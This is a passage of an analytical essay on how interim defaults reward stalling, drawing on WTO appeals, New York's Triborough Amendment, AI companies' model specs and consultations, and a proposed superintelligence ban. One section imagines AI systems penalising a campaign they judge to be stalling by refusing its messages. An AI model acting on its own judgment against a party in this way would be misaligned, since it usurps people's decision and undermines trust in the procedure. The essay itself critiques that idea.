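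Governments that want the appeal judges back also file appeals that nobody can hear. In 2023 China appealed a ruling against its retaliatory tariffs and blamed American obstruction for the lack of judges to hear the appeal, Third World Network reported. In September 2025 the European Union, a leading supporter of arbitration, appealed a ruling that its duties on Indonesian biodiesel were illegal. Indonesia said this contradicted the Union's principles. The Union replied that it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to accept arbitration, and that Indonesia had itself appealed an earlier loss when nobody could hear the case.

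The Union's reply makes sense as reciprocity. If it obeyed every ruling against it while its opponents appealed the rulings against them, they would have less reason to join the arrangement. But the policy also lets the Union keep duties that a panel has found illegal, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

The United States appealed again in February 2026, this time to protect Inflation Reduction Act tax credits that favoured domestic products (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Naidu sees this as evidence that countries demanding stricter rules on others' subsidies can run prohibited schemes themselves without serious consequences (2026, *Into the Void*).

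Appeals were pending in 25 disputes at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's annual report (2023). This is higher than Pahis's count of 18 because it includes older appeals such as Thailand's. According to Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body*, which cites the WTO, 32 rulings had been appealed into the void by April 2025. Governments have appealed at least three more since then.

The arbitration arrangement has also grown. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, it reached 62 WTO members, counting the European Union's states separately, and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined. According to WTO Plurilaterals, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. Binding appeals may have caused this, or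 friendlier trading partners may have been more likely to join.

If respondents could always escape without consequence, complainants would have little reason to bring cases against governments outside the arrangement. New complaints fell from an average of 24 a year to about seven between 2020 and 2022, though the pandemic may have contributed. But 14 of the 22 complaints filed in those years involved at least one government that had not joined. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports a partial recovery. The legal scholar Robert Howse argues in IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's old rulings, which may help explain why governments still trust the panels. An unenforceable ruling evidently still has some value to the winner, perhaps in negotiations or public opinion.

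### Expired contracts in New York

New York's Taylor Law of 1967 gave public employees the right to bargain collectively and kept an older ban on their strikes. Contracts end on a fixed date, but negotiations over the next contract can continue long after it. The interim default is the pay and conditions that apply in between.

New York's public-sector bargaining law did not at first settle which terms applied between contracts. In 1972 the state board that administers the law ruled, in a case about the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, that employers could not change pay, hours and other compulsory subjects of bargaining while talks continued. They could still change other matters, such as class sizes and minimum staffing. In 1977 the state's highest court held that employers did not have to pay new "steps" after a contract expired. Steps are the automatic raises that most New York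 teachers receive for each of their first 20 or more years of service.

The legislature overrode this in 1982. Under the Triborough Amendment, an employer must continue all the terms of an expired contract until the parties negotiate a new one, unless the union strikes. A year later the board confirmed that those terms included salary steps.

Both the court and the legislature could say they were preserving the status quo. The court's rule froze each teacher's salary, while the legislature's freezes only the salary schedule, so many salaries still rise. The Empire Center, a think tank that wants the amendment repealed, gives the example of a new teacher in Suffolk County whose pay would rise by an average of 6% a year even if the schedule stayed frozen for a decade. But some of that increase would be for earning a master's degree and taking further courses, not just for years of service.

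### What each side says about the amendment

The Empire Center argues that unions now hold out whenever an employer wants concessions. In 2011 the state's second-largest employee union voted on a contract that included unpaid leave. One member told a newspaper, "We have the Triborough Amendment — why do this to yourself?" The members rejected the contract by a sizable margin. A few weeks later they approved a slightly revised version, after the governor released the names of employees who would lose their jobs. The amendment protected the terms of employment but did not prevent layoffs, so the governor could still make having no agreement worse for the members.

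Police and firefighters are in a stronger position than most public employees, who have no right to binding arbitration when talks fail. The Empire Center reports that, after the amendment, the board ruled that arbitrators could not change an existing contract without the union's consent, and that an employer could not start arbitration unless the union gave up its right to the old terms or asked for arbitration itself. A union with a valuable guarantee against layoffs can therefore stop after mediation and keep the guarantee indefinitely. According to the Empire Center, no employer had ever got to arbitration over a union's objection. This is the clearest opportunity for stalling in the New York case, although the rulings don't show how often unions use it.

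Critics also stress the expense. The Empire Center estimates that guaranteed raises cost $140 million a year for the state government, $150 million for New York City's teachers and $93 million for schools elsewhere. *Learning About the Triborough Amendment and the Taylor Law*, published by the RVCTA, a local teachers' union, says that continuing an expired contract typically costs about 1% of a school budget. These estimates need not conflict, since 1% of many large budgets is a lot of money. Neither measures how much the amendment adds to spending, because a new contract might have included the same step raises.

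Of the cases the critics cite, New York City's teachers held out the longest. Their contract expired in October 2009, and the Manhattan Institute's *Pre-Retroactive Pay Raises* puts the raises they received over the next four years at $1.2 billion. Average pay rose by nearly 12%, faster than inflation, for the 57,983 teachers who had not reached the top of the pay scale.

These raises made waiting easier, but they don't show who wanted to wait. Other city unions had won raises of 4% a year in the previous round of bargaining. The Manhattan Institute quotes an estimate that giving teachers the same would have added $3.5 billion to the 2014 budget. If the teachers expected similar raises, the new contract was worth more to them than the old one, and by the stalling condition the city gained from delay. A promise to pay the raises retroactively would reduce that gain. If the teachers instead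 expected to make concessions without winning such raises, they had good reason to keep the old contract.

Unions say that employers were the ones who stalled before 1982. According to the RVCTA, management could drag out talks until a contract expired and then impose new terms on employees who were not allowed to strike. Richard Casagrande and Deborah Milham, lawyers for the state teachers' union, argue in Clarion's *Why We Defend Triborough* (2011) that repeal would again give employers a reason to stall. The Empire Center replies that the 1972 ruling would still protect pay, hours and health insurance. The union's argument is therefore strongest for the years before 1972, and for matters that the ruling left open, such as class sizes and retirees' benefits.

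The two sides also disagree about who supported the amendment. Casagrande and Milham say it had strong backing from labour and management. The Empire Center quotes letters from the school boards' association and New York City's mayor, Edward Koch, who both opposed it. Koch warned that unions would have no reason to negotiate difficult provisions.

Unions cite a drop in strikes as evidence that the amendment brought labor peace. Public-sector strikes peaked at 28 in 1975, and Casagrande and Milham say that no year after the amendment had more than four. Comparing those years with the peak exaggerates the fall. The Empire Center also notes that large strikes became rarer in the rest of the country, where most union members had no such guarantee. It suggests that President Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 and the economic boom that began in 1983 contributed to the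 decline. The amendment may still have helped, because a union that strikes loses the amendment's protection.

The RVCTA also notes that only 53 of more than 700 school districts were at impasse at the start of the 2009–10 school year. But a district can negotiate under an expired contract for a long time without reaching a formal impasse. The school boards' association assumed in its cost estimate that a quarter of contracts expire each year without an immediate successor, which would mean about 175 districts. We can't tell from either number whether negotiations became longer. To find out, a researcher would have to compare their length before and after 1982, preferably with a state that did not change its law as a comparison.

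### Comparing trade disputes with labour contracts

The trade case gives better evidence about incentives, mainly because the favoured side is easier to identify. A respondent that appeals into the void has already seen the ruling it wants to avoid, whereas a union can only guess whether the next contract would be better than the old one. That depends on the economy and on what the employer can afford, so the same amendment can reward a union for waiting in a recession and an employer for waiting in a boom.

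Governments also change roles. A government that is a respondent this year may be a complainant next year and want rulings in its favour to take effect. It therefore has a reason to accept binding appeals before it knows which disputes are coming, as most of the arbitration arrangement's members have done. New York's unions and public employers keep the same roles, so the unions have no comparable reason to give up a default that protects them in every negotiation, and the employers have no comparable reason to defend it.

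New York is useful for further research because the amendment affects some employees much more than others. Teachers at the top of the pay scale receive no more annual steps, so their pay stays flat under an expired contract while prices rise. If steps cause unions to hold out, districts where most teachers have reached the top should settle sooner than districts with many younger teachers, at least when employers offer similar terms. The difference should also be larger since 1982 than in the previous five years, when employers did not have to pay the steps.

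## Whether an AI's interim default would reward obstruction

A treaty or a statute fixed the interim default in the trade and labour disputes. For an AI system, a company fixes it by training the model and writing rules for it, and everyone who uses the model then gets the same default. We can set out the worry that this would encourage stalling as an argument with five premises:

1. Whatever an AI system does on a contested question while the decision is pending benefits someone, even if it refuses to help.
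2. The benefit is large, because one default reaches very many users.
3. The favoured side can slow the procedure that is supposed to settle the question.
4. Slowing the procedure is cheap.
5. Nothing forces the procedure to end.

Therefore the interim default rewards obstruction.

The argument's first premise is too weak. A side that benefits from the default gains by stalling only if it prefers the default to the verdict it expects by more than the cost of stalling, so the premise has to claim that some side does. With the earlier figures of a 40% chance of permission and a stalling cost of 20, neither side would gain by stalling under a default worth between 20 and 60 a month to supporters. The argument can therefore succeed only for particular defaults.

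### The defaults now in force

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public, frequently revised document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version contains a rule on almost exactly the question before the assembly. The model must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but it may write political content for a broad audience. For example, it may draft a speech on why a candidate is the best choice at the next election, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

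One of OpenAI's examples is a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should not tailor its persuasion to him, because then anyone could get tailored arguments by posing as the target. It should still give him general arguments for the other side, and OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation. OpenAI revised its Model Spec again that December to add principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

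In terms of the example, this is permission within limits. But OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale, which is close to refusal. The interim default may therefore favour whichever campaign cares less about following the policies. A campaign that obeys them gets no help with its messages, while one that ignores them and escapes notice gets speeches and leaflets, though not personalised texts.

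OpenAI accepts that a model can steer its users by refusing to engage with controversial topics, as well as by concealing facts or omitting viewpoints. It says that on a moral question such as euthanasia, the model should normally describe the law, social norms and different cultural views without taking a position, unless the user asks for something else. Yet OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Inaction may well be safer when acting could do irreversible harm, but someone can still benefit from it.

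Anthropic trains its model Claude using a long description of the values and character it wants the model to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the present version in January 2026. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to make Claude useful for political conversations while preventing election-related abuse. The two campaigns would disagree about where use becomes abuse.

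Ordinary users also seem to disagree about such limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), which is based on *PRISM*, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, found that restrictions on AI systems were openly controversial. A developer that trains a single model on everyone's combined preferences will therefore serve some users better than others. This supports the weak form of the first premise, but it does not show that any of these users expects a future verdict to leave them worse off, and few of them are likely to be following a procedure they could obstruct.

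### How much one default is worth

Suppose a default affects *N* messages a month. Each message is worth *d* to the favoured side under the default and, on average, *v* under the expected verdict. Stalling pays if

*N* × (*d* − *v*) > *c*.

The cost *c* barely changes with *N*, because one legal challenge delays the verdict for every message. If each message is worth one cent more under the default and the lawyers charge 50,000 dollars a month, stalling is profitable above five million messages a month. This is the best argument for the second premise, because in the past few rules made by a single company applied to so many conversations.

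But someone has to gain enough from the default to make stalling worthwhile. A firm that sells texting tools to campaigns might earn a little on every message and find the lawyers worth paying. Ten million voters who each gain slightly from a ban have too little at stake individually to hire lawyers, and they would struggle to split the legal costs.

Most conversations with AI have little to do with such disputes. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week before the midterms. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election rules were rarer, at about one in 50,000. These figures probably understate what campaigns do, because a campaign that sends bulk texts is unlikely to write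 them in a consumer app, and one request for a template can lead to a million messages.

It is largely true that most questions about AI behaviour attract no organised sides. OpenAI puts as many of its instructions as it can at a level that users can override by making their wishes clear. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate will get some swearing. Nobody needs to delay a collective decision about a default that each person can change. However, the rule on targeted political persuasion is at the top level, where neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can alter it. The five-premise argument applies to rules of this kind when a wealthy or well-organised party has a stake in them.

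### Who can slow a public consultation

The campaigns can slow the hypothetical assembly by asking for more witnesses and challenging the evidence. The public had no such powers in the consultations that AI companies have held so far.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the company had selected, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

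OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of a language model, turned these disagreements into proposed rule changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest. They did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the hierarchy. There are good reasons for this, since the top-level rules include those against helping people build weapons. But it gives the public least influence over the rules that users cannot change for themselves, where a collective decision matters most.

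OpenAI had a reason for caution on political persuasion. Participants compared individual replies, so they did not necessarily consider what would happen if someone used a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. The company concluded that more consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input. This is a fair criticism of its own method, but it is also a request for more time from the company that wrote the existing rule, and it includes no deadline or specific question for the experts. By the standard suggested earlier for the campaigns, an assembly would be entitled to ask for a deadline and a specific question.

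Other exercises left the company with similar control. After its 2023 consultation, Anthropic found that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard set, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers attempts at democratic alignment. Further experiments that OpenAI had funded through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty in combining views on polarising issues. According to the survey, the industry does not seem to have meaningfully adopted such efforts. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users hoped and feared from AI. The company says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it changes Claude's behaviour in response to such research, but it decides which changes to make.

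*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) says that stakeholders in these projects give input but have no power over the final model. The third premise is therefore false of everyone in existing consultations except the company that runs them. A campaign could not have held up OpenAI's survey, and would have had little reason to try, because the result was not binding.

Giving the public more power may make a procedure easier to obstruct than a survey, though this is hardly a reason to prefer the survey. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles chosen by a majority in Anthropic's process would govern the model even for users who had rejected them. If the principles were binding, those users would have good reason to want a right of appeal. Bachmann and colleagues would also let the public influence the choice of training data, the labelling of examples and the training objective,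 which would give the losing side another decision to contest at each stage.

### When the company also controls the timetable

One company can set the default, hold the consultation, interpret the answers and decide when to close the matter. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from many departments approves the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the constitution does not settle who must approve amendments, but he also thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult. A Lawfare article leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have meaningful authority to change it.

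A company in this position loses almost nothing by delaying a decision, since it only has to leave the next meeting unscheduled. The fourth premise therefore holds in its strongest form. If *c* is zero, the range of defaults that reward nobody for stalling shrinks from 20–60 to exactly 40. A company that shared either campaign's interests would gain from delay under any default that favoured its side even slightly.

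OpenAI could benefit from either a permissive or a restrictive default. A permissive default brings in customers, while a restrictive one may prevent a scandal, and the aims of the Model Spec include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell which default the company would want to prolong.

When the public only gives advice, a company usually has little need to delay the verdict, because it can ignore it. Delay still helps the company avoid the criticism that comes with rejecting a published recommendation. But the companies in the example have promised to follow the verdict, so delay is the only way for them to keep their own rule without breaking their word. Such a promise is worth much less if the company making it controls the timetable.

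None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has stalled a decision. OpenAI published the data from its consultation, acknowledged that its partly automated method might lack legitimacy, and promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of its rules. A company trying to suppress the subject would probably have done none of these things. Even if everyone at the company is honest, the conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to control the timetable.

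Developers can change a default at will, but that may not solve the problem. A company that sees a campaign stalling to keep the messages can stop its models from writing them. OpenAI usually writes its rules to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead, though it admits that training may lag behind them. But a company has to want to make the change. If it keeps revising the rule during the assembly's work, each campaign also has a reason to lobby the company, which may be easier to persuade than an assembly chosen by lottery.

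Some parties are powerful enough to press for a change without waiting for any procedure. In February 2026, the United States Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, reports that the disputed limits came from a contract, because Claude's constitution does not govern military deployments. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Stalling is a less reliable way to preserve a default when a company's most powerful customers can try to renegotiate it privately than when it is fixed by law.

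### Competition between systems

Any one company's default seems less important because users who dislike it can switch to another AI system. Suppose four of five suitable systems refuse to write personalised messages and the fifth writes them. Full permission would bring a campaign a benefit of 100 a month, and having to move to the fifth system reduces that by 10. The default across the whole market is still worth 90 a month to supporters, although most companies refuse.

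The effect on stalling depends on which systems the verdict will bind. If it will bind all five, supporters expect 40 a month from it, so they gain 90 − 40 − 20 = 30 from each month of delay. If every company had refused, the interim default would have favoured opponents. Because one company is permissive, supporters have the incentive to stall instead.

If the verdict will bind only the four systems that already refuse, supporters get 100 if they win and still get 90 if they lose. With a 40% chance of winning, they expect

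0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94.

The default gives them 90, so they prefer a decision, and opponents would gain only 4 by delaying it but lose 20. Nobody stalls, because the assembly's decision hardly matters. Switching therefore removes the incentive to stall only when it also lets people avoid the assembly's decision, which is bad for anyone who wanted the public to decide.

### Faster deliberation

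AI might shorten the procedure itself. Citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members, and adding more would normally require more facilitators and time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes how language models could prompt participants to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions. Each additional participant would then cost little, and the price of running models of a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

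Giving an assembly an AI summary of 10,000 submissions on its first morning might save weeks, but members would still need time to reconsider their views, and campaigns would still have the right to call another witness. AI also makes objections easier to produce, so overall it could either shorten or lengthen a contested procedure.

AI systems could instead work out for themselves what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the view that an AI should act on agreements that the affected people would endorse. Since reaching such agreements is slow and costly even for advanced AI, they propose that a system choose between real negotiation, a simulated negotiation and stored rules, depending on the stakes. In one formal version, it picks the method that maximises

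expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Because the system uses the Nash product, it has to decide what would happen without an agreement. If it uses the interim default as that baseline, its simulated agreement will favour the same side as the default, just as the campaigns' own settlement did. A simulation takes seconds, so it removes the delay, but it doesn't make the starting point any fairer. Levine and colleagues still regard real bargaining as particularly important in new situations that involve many parties, and the dispute over campaign messages is one of these.

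### Changing the default when someone stalls

If a fixed default rewards stalling, an AI system could change the default in response. Suppose the systems normally permit the messages but refuse them for a month whenever they judge that the data campaign has requested a postponement in bad faith. The campaign would then lose the benefit it was trying to prolong.

On paper, the system would not have to judge very accurately. If it recognises a staller with probability *h*, a staller can expect the default to be worth 100 × (1 − *h*) during the delay. With the usual 40% chance of winning and a cost of 20, stalling pays only if

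100 × (1 − *h*) − 40 > 20,

so a system that catches more than 40% of stallers deters them. An honest campaign that values another month of evidence at 30 would still ask for it unless the system wrongly punished more than 70% of honest requests.

However, the volunteer campaign now has a reason to make the data campaign look guilty of stalling. It gets nothing while the messages are permitted and 100 a month once the systems refuse them. It could get a supposed ally of the data campaign to file a frivolous objection. If the trick costs 20 and works with probability *f*, it brings an expected 100*f* − 20 for the month, compared with the 60 the campaign would expect from a prompt verdict. Staging a delay is therefore worthwhile only if the trick works more than 80% of the time. But if the assembly is already late because a witness is ill, the campaign has no prompt verdict to give up, and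 blaming its rival is worthwhile if it works more than 20% of the time. False accusations about real delays are therefore a greater danger than staged delays.

Judging good faith is hard even for people who know the parties, and AI systems have not always recognised that a question is contested. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented cases involving conflicting aims, disagreement between legitimate stakeholders or missing information. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it appropriately in only 13.7% of their 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The test was a small demonstration, and better models may do well on it, but they would still need to infer a campaign's motives from filings that a competent lawyer would write with the AI judge in mind.

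A more accurate model would still raise the problem of authority. If the system switched off one campaign's messages weeks before an election, it would be penalising a party to the dispute because of its own opinion of that party's honesty. Voters would have reason to suspect the company that trained it. This remedy is weakest when the company itself is stalling, because the model would have to act against the organisation that writes its rules and can retrain it.

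Nobody appears to have tested directly whether an AI system's interim default leads people to obstruct a decision. Levine and colleagues used prompts to steer a model between following rules and simulating a bargain, and compared effort with accuracy. Their experiment provides no evidence on how AI agents bargain when failing to agree leaves one of them with a favourable default, or when a deadline is approaching. A simple test would give pairs of agents the payoffs of the two campaigns, let either postpone the verdict at a cost of 20, and assign the default at random. The results would apply most directly to campaigns that let agents handle their procedural work. Human campaigners might be more patient or more worried about their reputations.

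### Prohibitions with no end date

The fifth premise is stronger than the argument needs when there is an election, since six weeks of delay can be enough. It becomes important when people propose to forbid something until humanity agrees that it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

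If governments adopted the proposal, prohibition would be the interim default and the verdict would come when both conditions were met. The statement sets no deadline for meeting them and names no one to decide whether they have been met. Opponents of superintelligence could therefore keep the prohibition in force by withholding their agreement, without filing any objections. The number of scientists needed to do this depends on the meaning of "broad". Among 1,000 qualified scientists, 101 could prevent a consensus defined as 90%, while a threshold of 60% would require 401. Some would withhold agreement because the evidence did not convince them, which is not stalling, but a scientist who had decided never to agree could give the same reasons.

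Supporters of the prohibition can reply that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to impose the risk. The people who build superintelligence would expose everyone else to its dangers, including people who never consented and would receive little of the profit. A drug company, similarly, has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. An unnecessary prohibition may also be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to build, since governments can lift a prohibition but might not be able to regain control of a superintelligence. Lifting it would not, however, help people who had already died of diseases that the technology would have cured.

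The reply is a good argument for starting with prohibition, but not for a prohibition without a test that developers could pass. Drug regulators tell companies what kinds of trials they expect, so a company that bears the burden of proof knows how to meet it. Governments could likewise specify in advance what evidence of control they would accept. Writing such a test may be beyond present science, and some of the relevant evidence might come only from building the forbidden systems. Someone who opposes lifting the prohibition could honestly cite both difficulties as reasons to wait.

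A rough calculation can show when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as one year of superintelligence would do good. Another year of prohibition is justified if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Early years of safety research might easily achieve this. If research later slowed until each year reduced the chance by only 0.01 points, the prohibition would do more harm than good, even if a tenth of scientists still objected. The two sides would disagree about every number, and anyone who thinks a catastrophe would end human history will put the ratio of harm to good far above 1,000.

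The prohibition is only a proposal for now, so companies may try to build superintelligence, subject to any narrower laws, while governments discuss whether to stop them. This interim default favours a company that expects a prohibition, since such a company gains from every month in which governments fail to agree. If the prohibition took effect, the incentive to delay would pass to people who never want superintelligence built.

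Some philosophers have proposed a much longer wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe from extinction, it should spend a long period thinking about what future it wants. He and William MacAskill call this the *long reflection*. The interim default would be to avoid irreversible choices, such as permanently redesigning human nature. Since the future could last for billions of years, humanity might lose comparatively little by spending even centuries in thought.

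The proposal's main attraction is that little would be lost by waiting, but this also means there would be little pressure to finish. People comfortable with existing arrangements could always ask for another generation of discussion. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible change for so long would require global coordination strong enough to count as world government. The officials of such a government would have a personal stake in prolonging the reflection, because many of their powers would end with it. They would also be well placed to influence what people came to believe in the meantime, and so whether anyone still wanted the reflection to end.

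## Deadlines and what happens when they expire

A prohibition with no end date never forces anyone to decide, so an obvious remedy is to set a deadline. The deadline's effect depends on its *expiry outcome*, meaning whatever takes effect if the date passes without a decision. If the expiry outcome suits one side, that side has a reason to let the deadline pass.

### Working backwards from the last month

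Suppose the AI companies permit personalised campaign messages for six months, and will refuse them for good if the assembly has not decided by then. Supporters seem to be favoured, because permission is in force. To find out which side gains by stalling, we have to work backwards from the last month.

As before, 100 a month is at stake, the assembly has a 40% chance of allowing the messages, and a side that postpones the vote loses 20 for each month of delay. Suppose also that the dispute matters for 24 months and that the assembly can vote at the start of any of the first six.

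At the start of the sixth month, a vote would give opponents an expected 60 in each of the 19 months left, or 1,140. If they postpone it, they gain nothing that month and lose 20, but the 18 months of refusal that follow are worth 1,800. That leaves them with 1,780, so they postpone. In the fifth month, everyone can foresee this. A vote would then give opponents 1,200, while postponing twice would give them 1,760. The same reasoning applies back to the first month.

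| Vote possible at the start of | Opponents' gain from holding out until expiry | Supporters' loss if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 240 | 360 |
| Month 2 | 320 | 420 |
| Month 3 | 400 | 480 |
| Month 4 | 480 | 540 |
| Month 5 | 560 | 600 |
| Month 6 | 640 | 660 |

Opponents therefore gain by stalling from the first day, even though the messages they dislike are permitted throughout. Supporters would gain 40 a month by stalling if there were no deadline, but the deadline makes them want an immediate vote.

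If the default is permission for twelve months and then refusal for twelve, each side has a period in which it wants delay. While more than six months of permission remain, opponents prefer a vote, because waiting for the deadline would mean putting up with the messages for too long. After that they prefer to stall. Supporters would like to use the messages for about six months and then hold the vote just before opponents start to prefer stalling.

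Now suppose the companies will stop all campaign work after six months, including the speeches and leaflets that both sides rely on, leaving each side with only 20 a month. At the last meeting, supporters expect 760 from a vote and 440 from postponing it, while opponents expect 1,140 and 340, so both want the vote. In the fifth month, supporters know that the vote will happen in the sixth, so they can safely give up 20 for another month of messages. They gain 40 by postponing, as they do in every earlier month, so the assembly doesn't vote until the last meeting.

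An expiry outcome that both sides dislike thus produces a decision, but only after five months of stalling. A shorter deadline would reduce the stalling, and so would some doubt about whether the assembly will be able to vote at the last meeting. If a witness's illness could prevent that vote, supporters would be 300 worse off without it than with it, and they would rather vote a month earlier once the chance of losing the vote this way exceeds about 13%.

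The companies' threat to refuse all campaign work also has to be credible. They would lose customers by carrying it out, and if the campaigns expect them to relent, the threat has no effect. If they do carry it out after an accidental delay, both sides suffer for 18 months for no good reason.

### Why agreements come late

In the example, supporters delay because they profit from the interim default. Parties with no such advantage also tend to settle at the last minute. On 31 July 2011, American political leaders agreed to raise the federal debt limit, three days before the government might have defaulted. In 2012 they settled a tax dispute late on New Year's Eve, hours before an across-the-board tax rise was due. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2016) attribute such delays to each side's optimism about its future bargaining power.

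In their model, Ann and Bob divide a dollar. Both can see how much bargaining power each has now, but each expects future events to help their own side. Suppose each expects to hold three-quarters of the power on a certain date, after which it will stop changing. Each then expects 75 cents from an agreement on that date. If a dollar on that date is worth more than 67 cents today, both expect more than 50 cents by waiting, and no division of today's dollar can satisfy them. In general, they wait if

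(optimism about power) × (influence of current power on the settlement) > cost of waiting.

Optimism here is the amount by which the two parties' expected shares add up to more than the whole, or 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. Current power influences the settlement most when it is likely to last, since a party that may be weak next month cannot demand much today.

Shortly before a deadline, power has little time left to change hands, so whoever holds it can get good terms. Earlier, each party can hope to be the stronger one by then, so both hold out. An upcoming election also gives parties a reason to hold out, because the winner will keep its power for years. After President Clinton vetoed a tax cut in 1999, House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate another because they hoped to win the presidency. They won it and passed a large tax cut in 2001. The incentive to hold out is weaker if nobody knows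 exactly when the deadline will fall.

The political scientist David Mayhew's figures fit this account. Between 1947 and 1990, Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. Simsek and Yildiz also predict a longer delay before elections in which the president cannot stand again, because both parties can be more hopeful. Congresses before such elections did seem to pass fewer important laws, but there were too few of these Congresses for the difference to be statistically significant.

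Ortner (2017), in *A theory of political gridlock*, presents a model that produces delay without assuming the parties are optimistic. Two parties bargain over a policy before an election, and the policy they agree on affects their popularity. The winner gets the benefits of office, which it cannot promise to share.

Suppose each party values office at 200. Fully permitting campaign messages is worth 60 to the data party as a policy, but voters dislike it, so the party's chance of winning falls to 40%, worth 80. Refusing permission is worth nothing to the party as a policy but raises its chance to 70%, worth 140. A halfway rule is worth 30 and gives it a 55% chance, worth 110. Each option is therefore worth 140 in total to the data party. If it expects 150 from leaving the question until after the election, it will reject every offer. Its rival gets 120 from any agreement and may expect only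 105 from waiting, but has no way to give the data party part of the difference.

Ortner finds that such gridlock arises only when the election is near, and is more likely when the race is close. It also arises only on issues where a party loses votes by getting its way. If a favourable deal wins a party votes instead, the parties always agree, and the election makes their agreements more equal.

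Both models predict fewer laws before an election, so we can't use Mayhew's figures to decide which is right. But the models imply different remedies. A trustworthy opinion poll might lead two overconfident campaigns to agree, but it wouldn't persuade a party that correctly expects to lose votes by agreeing. If voters pay no attention to the rules on campaign messages, only Simsek and Yildiz's mechanism can apply. Under either model, the last weeks before polling day are a bad time to need the campaigns' consent.

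A deadline usually strengthens whoever makes the final offer, because the other side must accept it or get nothing. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) shows how the other side can avoid this disadvantage if it can't tell which round is last. Suppose a proposer gets 100 from its own plan and 60 from the respondent's, and neither gets anything without a deal. A respondent who can count the rounds will accept any plan in the last one, so the proposer gets its own plan immediately. But if the respondent can't count them, it may reject even the final offer, hoping for a better one.

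Bargaining under a deadline can have several outcomes. One party may get its preferred plan at once, even if that party is the respondent, who never makes an offer. In another equilibrium, the respondent accepts the proposer's plan 60% of the time in each round, and the proposer insists on that plan until the last round. At that point, insisting gives the proposer a 60% chance of 100, which is worth as much as the certain 60 it gets by conceding. It therefore sometimes concedes and sometimes insists, and if it insists and the respondent refuses, the talks fail. They fail more often if the respondent is patient.

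Fixed instructions can have the same effect as forgetfulness. Wittbrodt gives the example of a committee whose mandate lists the terms it may accept, whatever the date. If the volunteer campaign sends delegates with such instructions, the data campaign will find it harder to threaten them on the last day, but both campaigns are more likely to end up with the expiry outcome. The effect is weaker when the parties can divide the benefits in any proportion. Impatient parties then agree at once, at least if they ignore the history of the talks.

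### Approval, refusal, a vote or a new decider

Under some procedures, silence counts as consent. When an American electricity grid operator files new market rules, they take effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission acts. In September 2021 the four commissioners split evenly over rules filed by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, so the rules took effect. The two commissioners who favoured them had no reason to compromise to win a third vote. Since 1995, WTO rulings have taken effect unless every member objects, which favours the winner of a dispute even more strongly.

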